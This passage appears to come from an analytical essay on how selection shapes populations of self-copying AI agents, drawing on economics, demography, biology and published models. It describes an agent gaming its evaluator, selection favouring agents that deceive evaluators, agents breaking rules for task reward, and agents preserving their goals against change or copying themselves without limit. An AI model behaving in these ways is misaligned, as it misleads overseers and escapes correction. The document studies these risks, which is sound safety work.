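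Alchian did not claim that managers are this helpless. Firms imitate successful rivals, and their imperfect imitations are sometimes useful innovations. They also learn by trial and error, but he thought this worked only if managers could tell whether a trial had succeeded, which is hard when the market is changing. The firm must also survive its bad trials long enough to find a good one.

Productivity statistics give some idea of how much improvement comes from each source. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, divided the growth of US manufacturing productivity between 1977 and 1987 much as the Price equation would. Roughly half came from factories that improved, about a quarter from new factories replacing less productive ones that closed, and most of the rest from factories that improved and expanded at the same time. Selection played a far larger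 role in retail. Their 2006 study of US retailing in the 1990s found that virtually all the growth in output per hour worked came from new stores replacing much less productive ones.

These figures compare factories and shops, not how their managers think. When a chain closes a poor shop and opens a better one, the change adds to the selection part of the total, even though the company planned both. Planning at one level can therefore look like selection at the level below.

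### Hannan and Freeman on the risk of reorganising

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman (1984) argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* that selection tends to favour organisations that change little. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. The routines that make an organisation reliable also make it hard to change. On this view, an old organisation may have survived because of the habits that its managers want to reform.

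Hannan and Freeman distinguished an organisation's core, which includes its mission, authority structure and basic technology, from features it can change more safely. After a change to the core, routines are untested and people must learn new roles. The organisation then faces some of the dangers of a newly founded one, and may fail before the benefits appear, even if the new design is better.

An example shows how large those benefits must be. Suppose companies normally have a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, but a 20 per cent chance in the year they reorganise. Out of every hundred companies in each group, 95 stable companies and 80 reorganisers survive the year. The surviving reorganisers must become about 19 per cent larger than the stable companies for the two groups to end up the same total size. If reorganising made every survivor 10 per cent larger, it would improve those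 companies, but selection would still favour companies that avoided it unless the gains kept growing in later years.

Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) tested the theory in *Resetting the Clock*, using the histories of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A newspaper's risk of closing rose immediately after a major change, then fell over time. Change was more disruptive for older newspapers, as the theory predicts. However, a newspaper that is already losing readers is more likely to try something drastic, so some closures may reflect the trouble that led to the change rather than the change itself. Because the risk later falls, an organisation that survives long enough can benefit from a change, much as the improving lineage in the earlier two-lineage example needed time to overtake the other.

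### Which conclusions carry over to AI agents

The arguments about culture and firms rest partly on human limitations that AI agents may not share. Agents can copy a skill in full, test many designs at once and inspect much of their own makeup.

Copying whole skills makes biased copying much more powerful. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* reports an experiment in which players who saw the full recipe for an item could easily reproduce it, while players who saw only part had to work out the missing combinations. An agent that receives another's file is like a player with the full recipe. The table of gains above would shift towards copying, because B could approach its maximum of one. The population would then quickly lose its variety, and further improvement would have to come mainly from guided variation.

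Exact copying can also narrow a whole population's search. The students who inherited an incomplete theory explored fewer wheels, but each chain had its own theory, so different chains explored different designs. If a thousand agents inherit the same note with the theory that only the weights' distance from the axle matters, all of them may neglect balance. An operator could reduce this risk by giving some agents test results without any explanation.

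The wheel experiment showed that improvement does not require a correct theory, and running trials in parallel strengthens that lesson. A chain of five students made 25 attempts. Testing all 20,736 wheels on the real track would take about a week of continuous rolling, but a thousand agents with an accurate simulator, each testing one wheel a second, would finish in 21 seconds. They could pick the fastest wheel without understanding why it was fastest. This works only if the simulator is accurate, and few problems have so few possible designs. Alchian's managers had no simulator, and an agent whose success depends on customers or other agents may not have a good one either, so the market would still do some of the selecting, as it does among firms.

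Because agents have access to their own workings, they can test changes in a way that companies cannot. An agent can copy itself, remove one tool from the copy and compare the results over hundreds of tasks, whereas a manager cannot run two copies of the same company, one with a new pricing policy and one without. The agent still has to run the experiment, because it cannot learn what a file contributes just by reading it, as the idle rule in AIDE²'s final agent showed. Mesoudi's claim that planners' predictions are fallible therefore applies to agents too, although his evidence about human forecasting errors does not measure how fallible agents are.

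Hannan and Freeman's argument applies only partly to AI agents. A company cannot easily undo a reorganisation, because staff leave and rivals take its customers. An agent that keeps its old files can test a successor in private and restore the previous version if something goes wrong. If this reduced the risk of failure in the example above from 20 to 6 per cent, a redesign would break even with a gain of about 1 per cent instead of 19. Selection would then work against change much less than it does among firms.

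Customers would still demand reliability, even though agents could change safely. A business that has connected its accounts to an agent wants tomorrow's version to behave like today's, and it may prefer a worse agent that never changes to a better one that changes every night. Such customers would reward stability for the same reason that Hannan and Freeman's customers do. Agents would avoid most of this pressure when they redesign things nobody else depends on, such as how they search for solutions, but not when they change how they deal with other people's systems.

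## When intention and selection pull in different directions

A population of agents can move away from what its members planned even when they plan every change they make. This happens when their changes reduce the number of successors they leave, or when a design that nobody aimed for leaves more successors than the one everybody wanted. In the Price equation, redesign and selection then move a trait in opposite directions. The aim that guides the choice of changes may belong to the agents, the developers who test them or the customers who pay for them, and selection can move the population away from all of these aims at once.

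### Restraint and small families

Humans have limited their own reproduction on a large scale. In many countries women now have fewer than about 2.1 children on average, the number that keeps a population steady when nearly all children survive. Most couples could raise more but choose to spend their time and money on other things. This choice lowers their fitness, and as with the agents that cut their successors' copying budgets, the long-run result depends on whether everyone's descendants keep making the same choice.

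People somewhat resemble their parents in how many children they have, through both genes and upbringing. People who want large families contribute more than their share to the next generation, and some of their children want large families too. In *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, Burger and DeLong (2016) argue on evolutionary grounds that demographers should not assume birth rates will stay low.

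Suppose 5 per cent of women belong to a large-family group and average 3 children, while the rest average 1.5. If every daughter stays in her mother's group, the large-family group doubles relative to the others in each generation. After four generations it makes up 46 per cent of the population, and the overall average has risen from 1.58 children to 2.19, above replacement, although neither group's average has changed.

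Real daughters often live differently from their mothers. Suppose that a fixed fraction of those born into the large-family group stay in it, that the others adopt the small-family habit, and that nobody moves the other way:

| Daughters who stay in the large-family group | Group's long-run share of the population | Long-run average number of children |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 60% | 2.4 |
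| 60% | 20% | 1.8 |
| 40% | 0% | 1.5 |

The group persists if more than half of its daughters stay, because it then replaces itself faster than the small-family women do. The population stops shrinking only if more than 70 per cent stay. Between 50 and 70 per cent, selection raises the birth rate without ending the decline. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*.

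*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models family size as part of a lifestyle that people acquire from their parents and from others. In the model, the resemblance between parents and children pushes fertility up over time, but fertility can stay low if new lifestyles keep appearing quickly. A new lifestyle that attracts people from every background has much the same effect as a lower figure in the left-hand column of the table, because it keeps drawing children from large families away from the large-family habit while selection continues to favour that habit.

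The forecast of a reversal also assumes that the inherited difference stays the same for several generations. An inclination that led to many children before reliable contraception may lead to few afterwards, so selection may favour different families from one century to the next. Few countries have had such low birth rates for much more than two generations, which is too short to test the long-run prediction.

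Agents can copy their files exactly, so if an agent's files place no limit on copying, nearly all its descendants could be unrestrained too. Suppose restrained agents leave one successor each and unrestrained agents leave 1.5. If no restrained lineage ever abandons its limit, restraint prevails only when more than a third of the unrestrained agents' successors adopt it in every generation. Schools, neighbours and television have influenced children from all kinds of family in this way. An agreement among agents to enforce restraint would have to convert or remove unrestrained copies at least as fast as that.

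### A flawed evaluator

Restraint fails when agents that share an aim are outnumbered by others that do not. Intention can also go wrong when all the agents try to improve but rely on a test that measures the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao analyse this case by giving the evaluator in their agent-directed model the wrong target. The best behaviour is still to choose action a 60 per cent of the time, and reproduction still depends on which action actually succeeds, but search and learning are both directed towards a different percentage.

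The lineage approaches the wrong target as fast as it would have approached the right one, and more search gets it there sooner. With the earlier example's settings, where each variant closes up to half of the remaining gap, a lineage that generates one variant per generation needs about 12 generations to cover 99 per cent of the distance to its evaluator's target, while one that generates ten needs about seven. The lineage's measured performance improves throughout, so anyone who looks only at the evaluator's scores will see nothing wrong.

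Once the lineage has settled on its mistaken target, it grows more slowly in the real environment than a lineage that behaves correctly. The regret formula gives the loss per generation when the target is substituted for the lineage's behaviour. A correctly behaving lineage, if one exists, gains ground at that rate. The table gives the approximate time, at average growth rates, for correctly behaving agents to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. All the other agents start by choosing action *a* 40 per cent of the time.

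| Evaluator's target for action a (the best is 60%) | Growth lost per generation (regret) | Generations until half the population behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.192 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 450 |
| 55% | 0.0051 | 1,800 |
| 59% | 0.0002 | 44,000 |

Agents lose the competition fairly quickly if their evaluator makes them much worse. A nearly correct evaluator brings most of the benefit at once, since a target of 55 per cent removes about 94 per cent of the original regret, but selection then takes a very long time to remove the rest. This slow correction matters little if the remaining error is as harmless as its small effect on growth suggests, but a great deal if the error harms people while hardly affecting how many copies the agent leaves.

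The correction also works only if a better lineage already exists. Lo and Zhao's model has no mutation, so a population in which every agent follows the flawed evaluator keeps the wrong behaviour forever. In practice this makes a shared test more dangerous than a private one. If ten companies each use their own benchmark, the company with the most accurate one may gradually win customers from the others. If all ten use the same flawed benchmark, their agents will make the same mistake, and there will be no better lineage to replace them. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that earned a perfect score by defeating its check would have done well under any evaluator with the same weakness.

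Lo and Zhao describe natural selection as an independent source of feedback about actual performance, but the feedback is about reproduction, which matches what people want only if they reward what they want. Suppose developers test their agents for modesty about what they know, while customers renew the agents that sound most certain. In the model's terms, the customers' choices define the optimum and the developers' test is the flawed evaluator. Selection would then slowly make the population overconfident, even though the developers' test was the better guide to people's interests.

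A companion paper, Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), models when AI reproduction and human interests coincide. In the model, AI behaviour affects how fast the human population grows, and human responses affect how many copies the AI systems leave. Selection can favour helping people even if the help immediately reduces an AI's reproduction, because people support the systems that help them. This works only while people can accurately direct their support to helpful systems and those systems still depend on it. The advantage can vanish if AI systems become more autonomous, if they become so numerous that limited human support is spread thinly, or if people lose the incentive to target it. Even if selection still favours some help, the amount may be too small for humans to survive.

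### Deception that pays

Developers want capable agents, but they can reproduce only the agents that look capable to them. Harris considers what happens if the difference between being useful and seeming useful affects reproduction. In this version of his model, each program inherits an underlying capability and a strategy for influencing evaluators, and its fitness is the sum of what the two contribute. They evolve independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor.

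Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every program sometimes produces a locked copy, average capability and average deception both rise to the highest levels that the programs can reach. For example, if capability can add at most 1.5 to fitness and deception at most 0.3, total fitness can reach 1.8, and locking guarantees that average fitness approaches that limit. It can do so only if capability and deception both approach their maximums, because even maximum capability cannot make up for missing deception.

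Neither the programs nor the developers need to intend this. A strategy in Harris's sense could be a habit of wording answers confidently, which an agent inherited with its prompt and which makes evaluators rate the agent more highly than it deserves. Boudry and Friederich objected that an agent must already be selfish before it has a reason to deceive. That objection has less force here, because the habit can spread without a reason as long as it leads evaluators to make more copies of the agent. The proof cannot settle whether deception brings present-day systems more copies, because the model assumes that it does.

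The assumption of independence favours developers in one respect, because it ensures that the winning agents are as capable as possible. If agents instead had to divide their effort between doing the work and impressing the evaluator, a less capable agent could win. Suppose an honest agent gets 1.2 successors per generation from its work, while another gets only 1.1 from its work but a further 0.2 from its presentation. The second lineage grows about 8 per cent faster per generation, and from equal numbers it outnumbers the honest one by eleven to one after thirty generations. The developers then have agents that do worse work but receive higher ratings.

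Selection also need not favor deception. If evaluators caught enough deceptive agents and stopped copying them, honest agents could leave more successors on average than agents using any deceptive strategy. Human evaluators would have to stay better at detecting deception than agents were at hiding it, and more capable successors designed by their parents might well be harder to check.

Harris proposes removing human judgment from reproduction. If programs earned copies through automatically scored performance on a well-defined computing task, selection would no longer favour impressing people. Programs could still exploit flaws in the score, so reward hacking would remain. Harris claims only that selection would stop favouring the skill of misleading people, and he calls this conclusion provisional.

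The proposal suits tasks such as sorting data quickly, where a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply to legal advice or care for a lonely person, because much of what people want from these is difficult to score without asking them. An automatic judge built on a language model would probably not solve the problem, since a model trained on human ratings may be open to the same persuasion as the raters. Objective tests also measure narrow skills, and Lo and Zhao's result applies to them as to any other evaluator. Replacing a human judge who can be fooled with a test that has the wrong target creates a different conflict between intention and selection.

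### When high fitness is good for people

Harris also asks whether people benefit once selection has driven fitness to its limit. He treats a population's benefit as the sum of what each running program contributes. Programs with the same fitness may differ in how much good they do, so he uses μ(f), the expected benefit from a program with fitness f. If μ is continuous and has finite limits, then under the same conditions of locking and bounded fitness, the population's expected benefit approaches μ(f\*), where f\* is the highest reachable fitness.

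The theorem makes the benefit predictable, but the benefit can still be negative. Suppose that programs with fitness 1 contribute 5 units of benefit on average and those with fitness 1.5 contribute 8, but those with fitness 2, the maximum, do net harm of 3 because they win copies partly by making users dependent on them. As average fitness rises, observers would see the average benefit improve for a long time and then fall below zero. The eventual outcome depends on how benefit relates to fitness at the very top of the range, among designs that nobody has yet seen.

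Even when the expected benefit is positive at the highest fitness, the outcome can be harmful. Suppose that nine in ten designs with the highest fitness do 10 units of good and the tenth does 50 units of harm, so the expected benefit is 4. Locking can fill the population with copies of one design, which would presumably share its faults. People would then get either 10 or −50 from every copy, rather than a mix that averages 4.

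The theorem fails if harm has no limit. Harris's example is a benefit of log f, which is minus infinity for a program with zero fitness. If even one such program could cause a catastrophe, the expected benefit can still be minus infinity when these programs are a negligible share of the population. A milder version of the problem arises with finite harm. If one program in a million does ten million units of harm and each of the others does one unit of good, the average benefit is about −9. This average would eventually improve as the share of harmful programs kept shrinking, but the damage would happen before then.

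If fitness has no upper limit, Harris has no comparable guarantee. In his example of rapidly rising fitness, the failures that stay common may be harmful. He therefore suggests that bounded fitness may be safer. People who allocate computing could impose such a bound, for instance by capping the number of copies any program can receive in one round.

### Finishing the task or keeping the rule

People usually want an agent to complete its task and follow certain rules, but sometimes it cannot do both. For example, an assistant may receive an urgent request for a document that the person asking has no right to see. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, ask which response to such conflicts selection favours. As in Lo and Zhao's model, only the copies that chose the successful action reproduce, but here the two actions are completing the task and following the rule.

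Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the rest. Here too, a lineage grows fastest when its behaviour matches these frequencies, so that 80 per cent of copies do the task and 20 per cent follow the rule. If all of them did the task, the lineage would last only five generations on average. A copy that always did the task would succeed 80 per cent of the time, but a copy in the mixture succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so selection spreads a mixture that no copy would choose for its own benefit.

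This depends on all the copies having the same outcome. If each customer judged one copy independently, a lineage that always did the task would lose a fifth of its copies in every generation and still grow faster than any other. If the copies have the same outcome in half of all generations and separate outcomes in the rest, the lineage grows fastest when about 88 per cent of its copies do the task. Real agents probably face a mixture of shared and separate outcomes, because a regulator who bans a model affects every copy at once, while a dissatisfied customer usually affects only one.

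If the automatic scorer in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, checks only whether an agent completed its task, selection favours the lineage whose copies all do the task, whatever objectives its designers gave it. Once people start to reward conduct as well, that lineage soon dies out. In an illustration with 144 equally likely situations, conduct earns the reward in 61 per cent of generations, and a task-only lineage lasts 1.6 generations on average. Its extinction protects people less than it seems to, because the agents break rules until the lineage ends, and a developer who keeps taking new agents from the same sandbox will keep releasing the same behaviour.

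Brennan and colleagues interpret the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in these terms. The agents' only measure of success was capturing a hidden marker from a target program, and for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets the intended route was closed. They add that the evidence does not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour, and that some agents refused or held back. The model shows what selection would favour in such an environment, but not that selection produced those agents.

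### Rules that a large enough reward can outweigh

One remedy is to give the agent both objectives, with fixed weights. In the model, the agent observes two stakes, one for how much the task matters and one for how much the rule matters. It multiplies each by its weight, subtracts the second result from the first, and becomes more likely to do the task as the difference grows. If x is the difference, the probability of doing the task is

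1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Such an agent never rules out either action, so its lineage cannot die out in one generation. But a valuable enough task will make it likely to break any rule. In the illustration, people never reward the task when the rule's stakes are 2 or more. Brennan and colleagues choose the weights that lose the least growth overall, 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. With the rule's stakes at 2.5, the agent breaks the rule about 0.5 per cent of the time if the task's stakes are 1, about 29 per cent if they are 3, and about 97 per cent if they are 5. It breaks the rule more often than not once the task's stakes exceed about 3.4, which they call the rule's price.

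A designer could set the task's weight to zero, so that no reward could lead the agent to break a rule. The agent would then do the task at most half the time in every situation, even where people nearly always want it done. The same two weights apply everywhere, but people treat some rules as open to trade-offs and others as absolute.

An agent that learns separately in each situation avoids this. It counts how often the situation has come up, n, and in how many of those cases the environment rewarded the task, k. It then does the task with probability

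(α + k) / (α + β + n)

where α and β are positive numbers that represent its disposition before it had any experience. With both set to 1, it starts at one half. The size of the reward does not appear in the formula, so a more valuable task does not make the agent more likely to break a rule. After 139 cases in which people never rewarded the task, it breaks the rule with a probability of 1/141, or 0.7 per cent, whatever the stakes in those cases. In the illustration, this agent loses 0.005 of growth per generation after 20,000 generations, compared with 0.074 for the agent with the best fixed weights. It needs about 1,260 generations, or nine cases per situation, before it does better on average.

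Selection can produce the same behaviour without any learning. Suppose there are many lineages, each of which does the task with its own fixed probability, and these probabilities follow a Beta distribution with the same α and β. When the environment rewards the task, each lineage grows in proportion to its probability of doing the task. When the environment rewards conduct, each lineage grows in proportion to its probability of observing the rule. The formula above then gives the population's exact average probability after n cases. An operator who looks only at this average could not tell whether the agents had learned from people's responses or those responses had removed most of the lineages.

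In either case, the population comes to do what people reward, which may differ from what their rules require. If customers renew an agent that breaks a privacy rule in 80 per cent of cases, the population will settle on breaking it 80 per cent of the time. Brennan and colleagues use the term "socialization" for learning from human rewards, and warn that agents can learn bad conduct just as effectively in a badly designed or manipulated environment.

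### Unfamiliar situations and later training

Counting also works poorly in a situation the agent has never faced, because the formula then gives only the agent's starting disposition. With α and β at 1, that means breaking the rule half the time. The agent could instead draw on experience of similar situations. However valuable the task, its willingness to do it would then never exceed its starting disposition or the highest reward frequency it has seen, whichever is higher. That limit offers little protection if people nearly always rewarded the task in some situations the agent has faced, unless it gives most weight to situations where they never did.

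Learned restraint can also wear off. If the agent with 139 cases of experience returns to a sandbox that rewards only the task, it breaks the rule more than 10 per cent of the time after only 15 more cases, and half the time after 139. With ten times as much earlier experience, it would take ten times as many cases to reach the 50 per cent point. An agent that forgets its older experience is even more vulnerable. Experiments with small neural networks suggest that the training target and the retention of experience both matter, although Brennan and colleagues do not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

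A hard prohibition permanently sets the probability of an action to zero, so it cannot wear off. It suits rules for which one violation is disastrous. If an agent breaks a rule 0.7 per cent of the time, about seven of a thousand copies facing the same situation would break it, even though a single copy looks safe. But a prohibition also prevents the agent from learning that the rule was wrong. If people reward the forbidden action in one case out of a hundred, a lineage that never takes it will die out after about a hundred cases on average, and a lineage that occasionally broke the rule will replace it.

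## Whether planning agents can stop selection

An agent that can plan may foresee that a rival lineage with fewer scruples will replace its own, and it might try to stop selection instead of competing harder. Selection requires inherited differences that affect reproduction. Agents could copy themselves so exactly that no new differences arise, or all follow the same growth strategy so that their differences don't affect how many successors they leave. They could also find and remove any lineage that breaks the rules, as human breeders do now, but they would then have to police one another.

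### Copying without errors

Perry Metzger, an early enthusiast for advanced technology, compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to "trying to get rid of gravitation". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, replies that the useful question is how strong the selection is. He argues that competition for limited resources does not guarantee that the selection term of the Price equation is large, or that it stays the same long enough for selection to build anything.

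Corporations compete, go bankrupt and occasionally found other corporations, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If each company kept half of what made its parent distinctive, only about 6 per cent would remain after four generations, so earlier selection would leave almost no trace. Cells, by contrast, copy DNA accurately enough for a useful gene to spread and for a second gene that depends on it to arise later. Yudkowsky compares bankruptcy to the explosion of short-lived stars, which leaves a larger share of long-lived stars, but these do not pass their longevity on to new stars.

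He also estimates how much of a corporation's design could come from selection. A filter that removes half the candidates supplies one bit of information, so if nine in ten companies go bankrupt, selection supplies about 3.3 bits. Specifying a company's complex features takes hundreds of bits, and nearly all must come from the people who designed it.

Yudkowsky's other case is the nanodevice, an imagined molecule-sized machine that builds copies of itself. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, suggested encrypting the building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. A copy with damaged instructions would then fail instead of working slightly differently. An offspring assembled with a mistake would still receive the original instructions, so it would not pass the mistake on.

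Some assembly errors might reproduce themselves without changing the instructions, as when a faulty robot arm builds another faulty arm. Yudkowsky supposes that one such error shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. Starting from one device in a million, the faster type would need about two billion generations, or 63,000 years of uninterrupted doubling, to become half the population. The devices would run out of material long before then, because 266 doublings would use up all the atoms in the visible universe even if each device were a single atom. Selection can continue after that only if old devices keep dying and freeing material for new ones.

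Agents that edit themselves meet Yudkowsky's conditions more easily than either of his examples:

| Condition | Corporations | Encrypted nanodevices | Self-editing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members differ | Greatly | Hardly at all | As much as their edits make them |
| Differences affect reproduction | Yes, through profit and bankruptcy | Hardly at all | Yes, if cheaper or more popular agents get more copies |
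| Offspring stay like their ancestors | For a few generations | Almost perfectly | Perfectly, in any file that nobody edits |
| New members keep replacing old ones | Slowly | Only until material runs out | Often, since deleting an agent frees its computer |

An agent can guard its files against accidental changes with a checksum, a short number computed from a file that almost certainly changes if the file does. If a copy's checksum does not match the original's, the agent discards the copy. But an agent that deliberately edits its successor can compute a new checksum in the same step, so exact copying continues only if each agent keeps choosing it. Encryption has the same weakness if the agent holds the key.

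Yudkowsky's conditions are needed to build complex adaptations from small accidental changes. If agents design their successors, selection only has to choose among finished designs, and choosing one in a thousand takes about ten bits. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a single accidental change could cause a disaster. If each device contains a circuit that stops it from copying itself after a while, a mutation that breaks the circuit starts unlimited growth without adding any complexity.

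Exact copying doesn't remove existing differences between agents, and it makes them perfectly heritable. If 1 per cent of a population has a design that leaves 5 per cent more successors than the rest, and all agents copy themselves exactly, that design will make up 57 per cent of the population after a hundred generations. To stop selection this way, the agents would have to become uniform before they began copying exactly. Like Harris's locked copies, they could then no longer adapt to new conditions. Another of Yudkowsky's readers expected this handicap to push designers away from encryption eventually.

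### Protecting goals and its cost

Agents could redesign their tools and methods freely while keeping their successors' goals the same, which is called goal preservation. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known reason to expect it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that an advanced system of almost any design will develop certain tendencies unless its designers counteract them, including a tendency to make its goals explicit. In the transcript of his talk on the paper (2009), he imagines a chess program whose designers also want it to play checkers, so it has to decide how much each game matters. Economists represent such preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number.

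Once an agent has a utility function, it will use that function to judge any proposed change to itself, including a change to the function. Suppose an agent values only the number of books it preserves, and someone offers to make it value paintings instead. It would refuse because it predicts that its changed self would neglect books, even if that changed self would be perfectly satisfied. Omohundro concludes that almost all systems will protect their utility functions and the means by which they measure success, though he allows for exceptional systems that want to change their own utility functions.

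Goal preservation alone does not stop selection and can strengthen it. If agents in one lineage want to make as many copies of themselves as they can, agents in another want to preserve books, and both keep their goals from changing, selection has a lasting inherited difference to act on.

Protecting its goals is also likely to slow an agent's improvement. The agent has to test each successor and reject any whose goals it cannot verify, even if it works well. Verifying goals is easy when they are written in a short text file, but harder when they are tendencies spread through billions of weights, which an agent can judge only by behaviour, as human developers do.

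Suppose a careless lineage becomes 3 per cent fitter every generation, while a careful one rejects some good designs and gains only 2 per cent. They start equally fit, but the careless lineage has only one member for every million careful ones. It outnumbers them after about 54 generations. If it instead had a constant 5 per cent fitness advantage, it would need about 283 generations. Faster improvement is more dangerous than a constant advantage because the gap in fitness keeps growing.

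The careless lineage can win even if its edits often go wrong. If errors distorted the goals of 1 per cent of its successors in each generation so badly that they stopped reproducing, its growth would fall by only 1 per cent, and its faster improvement would soon outweigh that loss. Shulman expects competition to push agents towards alterations that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values. Careful agents have an advantage only if the errors they avoid are frequent or damage the agents' work, or if careless lineages eventually run out of improvements.

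### Different goals, same strategy

Competing lineages might keep different goals without selection favouring any of them. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that the future will probably be more altruistic than the present, although many people expect competition to eliminate concern for others. His argument has four main steps:

1. An agent that cares about the distant future does better, by its own standards, if it has more resources then. This is true whether it wants to fill the world with happy people or with copies of itself.
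2. A sufficiently good planner therefore survives, defends itself and grows now, and uses the resources for its own ends later.
3. If such planners can also give their values to their successors, lineages with different values will grow at about the same rate. Selection will not favour one lineage's values over another's.
4. Selection will favour patience, because agents that use up resources early have fewer with which to grow.

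Suppose two lineages each invest everything and grow by 5 per cent per period, one to build hospitals eventually and the other to build monuments. After 100 periods, each has about 132 times its original resources. A third lineage, which spends part of its income on present pleasures and grows by 3 per cent, has only about 19 times its original resources. In the Price equation, fitness then has zero covariance with wanting hospitals rather than monuments, but positive covariance with patience.

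Christiano offers an explanation for why evolution on Earth has not worked like this. Most animals do not reason from distant goals, so selection had to give them immediate drives to eat, mate and compete. Humans plan better, but they cannot copy their values accurately into their children. A charitable foundation has a similar problem because it must hire staff from the general population, and their values gradually replace the founder's. Machines that can copy their values could avoid both problems.

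This argument gives no reason to expect selection to improve values either. If half of the patient agents at the start want something terrible, they will still control about half the resources at the end. Christiano's optimism depends on his further claim that people's preferences about the distant future are much closer to their moral views than their everyday behaviour is.

Timing also matters, because selection can favour particular goals until agents become patient planners. Suppose that 1 per cent of early agents value copying for its own sake, and that this makes them grow 5 per cent faster per generation than the rest, which plan badly. If every agent became a perfect planner after 100 generations, those that value copying would already be 57 per cent of the population, and they would keep that share.

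#### Impatience, costs and forbidden means

Impatient agents can still decide what happens to everyone else. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, written during a 2024 fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, replies to Christiano that people with short-term aims often shape institutions for a long time. People who care about the distant future may be more hesitant, since they know that a drastic step could have enormous consequences and that they may be wrong about what is good. The patience that makes a lineage grow faster would then also make it slower to seize opportunities.

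Values also differ in how long they allow spending to be delayed. A lineage that wants to build monuments in a thousand years can put everything into growth until then. One that wants people alive today to live well has to feed and house them in the meantime. If this slows its growth by 1 per cent per generation, its share will fall from half of the population to one in a hundred in about 460 generations. Even perfect planning cannot remove this disadvantage, because care for living people cannot be postponed.

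Some values rule out certain methods, such as killing rivals or deceiving customers. The 2024 reply to Christiano illustrates this with three groups of people. Those who care about the distant future and share Christiano's values start at 1 per cent of the population and have a growth rate of 1.5. Fanatics who also care about the distant future start at 0.2 per cent and have a growth rate of 1.8. Everyone else cares mainly about the present and has a growth rate of 1.0. The first group's share peaks at just over 20 per cent, when fanatics already make up about half the population, and then declines while the fanatics' share keeps growing. The growth rates are invented, and the reply concedes that a fanatical group is unlikely to stay ahead permanently. But it finds it implausible that people with Christiano's values would always outgrow every fanatical group.

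A lineage that cares what happens after its own defeat is also vulnerable to threats. Suppose a hospital agent values some servers at 10 if it controls them, at 7 if a rival controls them but still treats patients, and at zero if they are destroyed. Fighting has a 40 per cent chance of destroying the servers, and otherwise each side is equally likely to win. The hospital agent expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.1 from fighting and 7 from surrender, so it gives way. A rival that values control at 10 and every other outcome at zero expects 3 from fighting and nothing from surrender, so it fights, and the hospital agent loses the servers even though it was equally likely to win.

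In 2025, critics raised the harder case of a lineage that wants expansion for its own sake. Suppose two lineages each have 100 units of resources and compete for a new block of 200, which they will divide in proportion to what each spends. If both want to have as much as possible afterwards, each does best by spending 50 and finishes with 150. But if one cares only about taking new resources, it spends all 100. The other then does best by spending about 41, which leaves it with about 117 units in total. The expansionist ends with about 141, the larger share, despite spending more.

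A deal could prevent the waste, but the expansionist would refuse any deal that gave it less than the 141 units it could win by fighting. With its original 100, it would then have at least 241 of the 400 units, so bargaining would save resources without protecting the other lineage's share. This result depends on whether extra spending wins extra resources. If 10 units were enough to secure an equal share and more made no difference, the expansionist would gain nothing from its extra spending. People who discuss this problem disagree about which assumption fits the settlement of space, the case they most often have in mind.

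### How bodies police their cells

If some lineages grow faster because of what they want, the others can protect themselves only by restraining the faster ones. Animal bodies restrain their own cells in this way. An adult human has roughly 30 trillion cells, which differ slightly because of mutations and could in principle compete, since a cell that divided faster than its neighbours would leave more descendants within the body.

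Bodies limit this competition in several ways. Every cell in a body descends from a single fertilised egg, so the cells start with almost no inherited differences. Only eggs and sperm give rise to the next body, so a liver cell gains no lasting descendants by dividing faster. Most cells divide only when other cells signal them to, and many can divide only a limited number of times. Cells with badly damaged DNA often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of those that do not.

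Cancer occurs when this policing fails. One cell's descendants accumulate mutations that disable several controls, and the variants that divide fastest or evade the immune system best become more common. Their success is usually temporary because the cancer dies with the body, but a few cancers spread to new hosts. Tasmanian devils pass a facial cancer to each other by biting, and a cancer that dogs transmit by mating has outlived its original host by thousands of years.

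The body's controls on selection among its cells evolved without planning. Animals that died of cancer before reproducing left no offspring, so selection among animals favoured these controls. Protection is weaker in old age, partly because cancers that appear after reproduction have little effect on the number of offspring. A population of agents could use foresight to police itself, instead of waiting for badly policed populations to die out. But if all agents belonged to one population, there would be no other to replace it after a failure.

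### Shulman's loyal copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes a way for software to police itself. He considers emulations, programs that imitate individual human brains closely enough to do the same work and that could be copied and deleted freely. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects.

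Competition would favour these groups because members that accept deletion can work in ways that others would resist. An operator could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest. Shulman expects wages to fall towards the price of running an emulation, since anyone can make more workers. Even a modest gain in productivity would then let loyal groups outbid individuals for computing time.

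The same methods could produce trustworthy police. Developers would test one emulation exhaustively, including in staged situations, and save it once they were satisfied with its loyalties. Copies of that saved state could fill a police force. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short period of work, before experience could change its values. The saved state would work like a fertilised egg, which gives every new body a uniform start.

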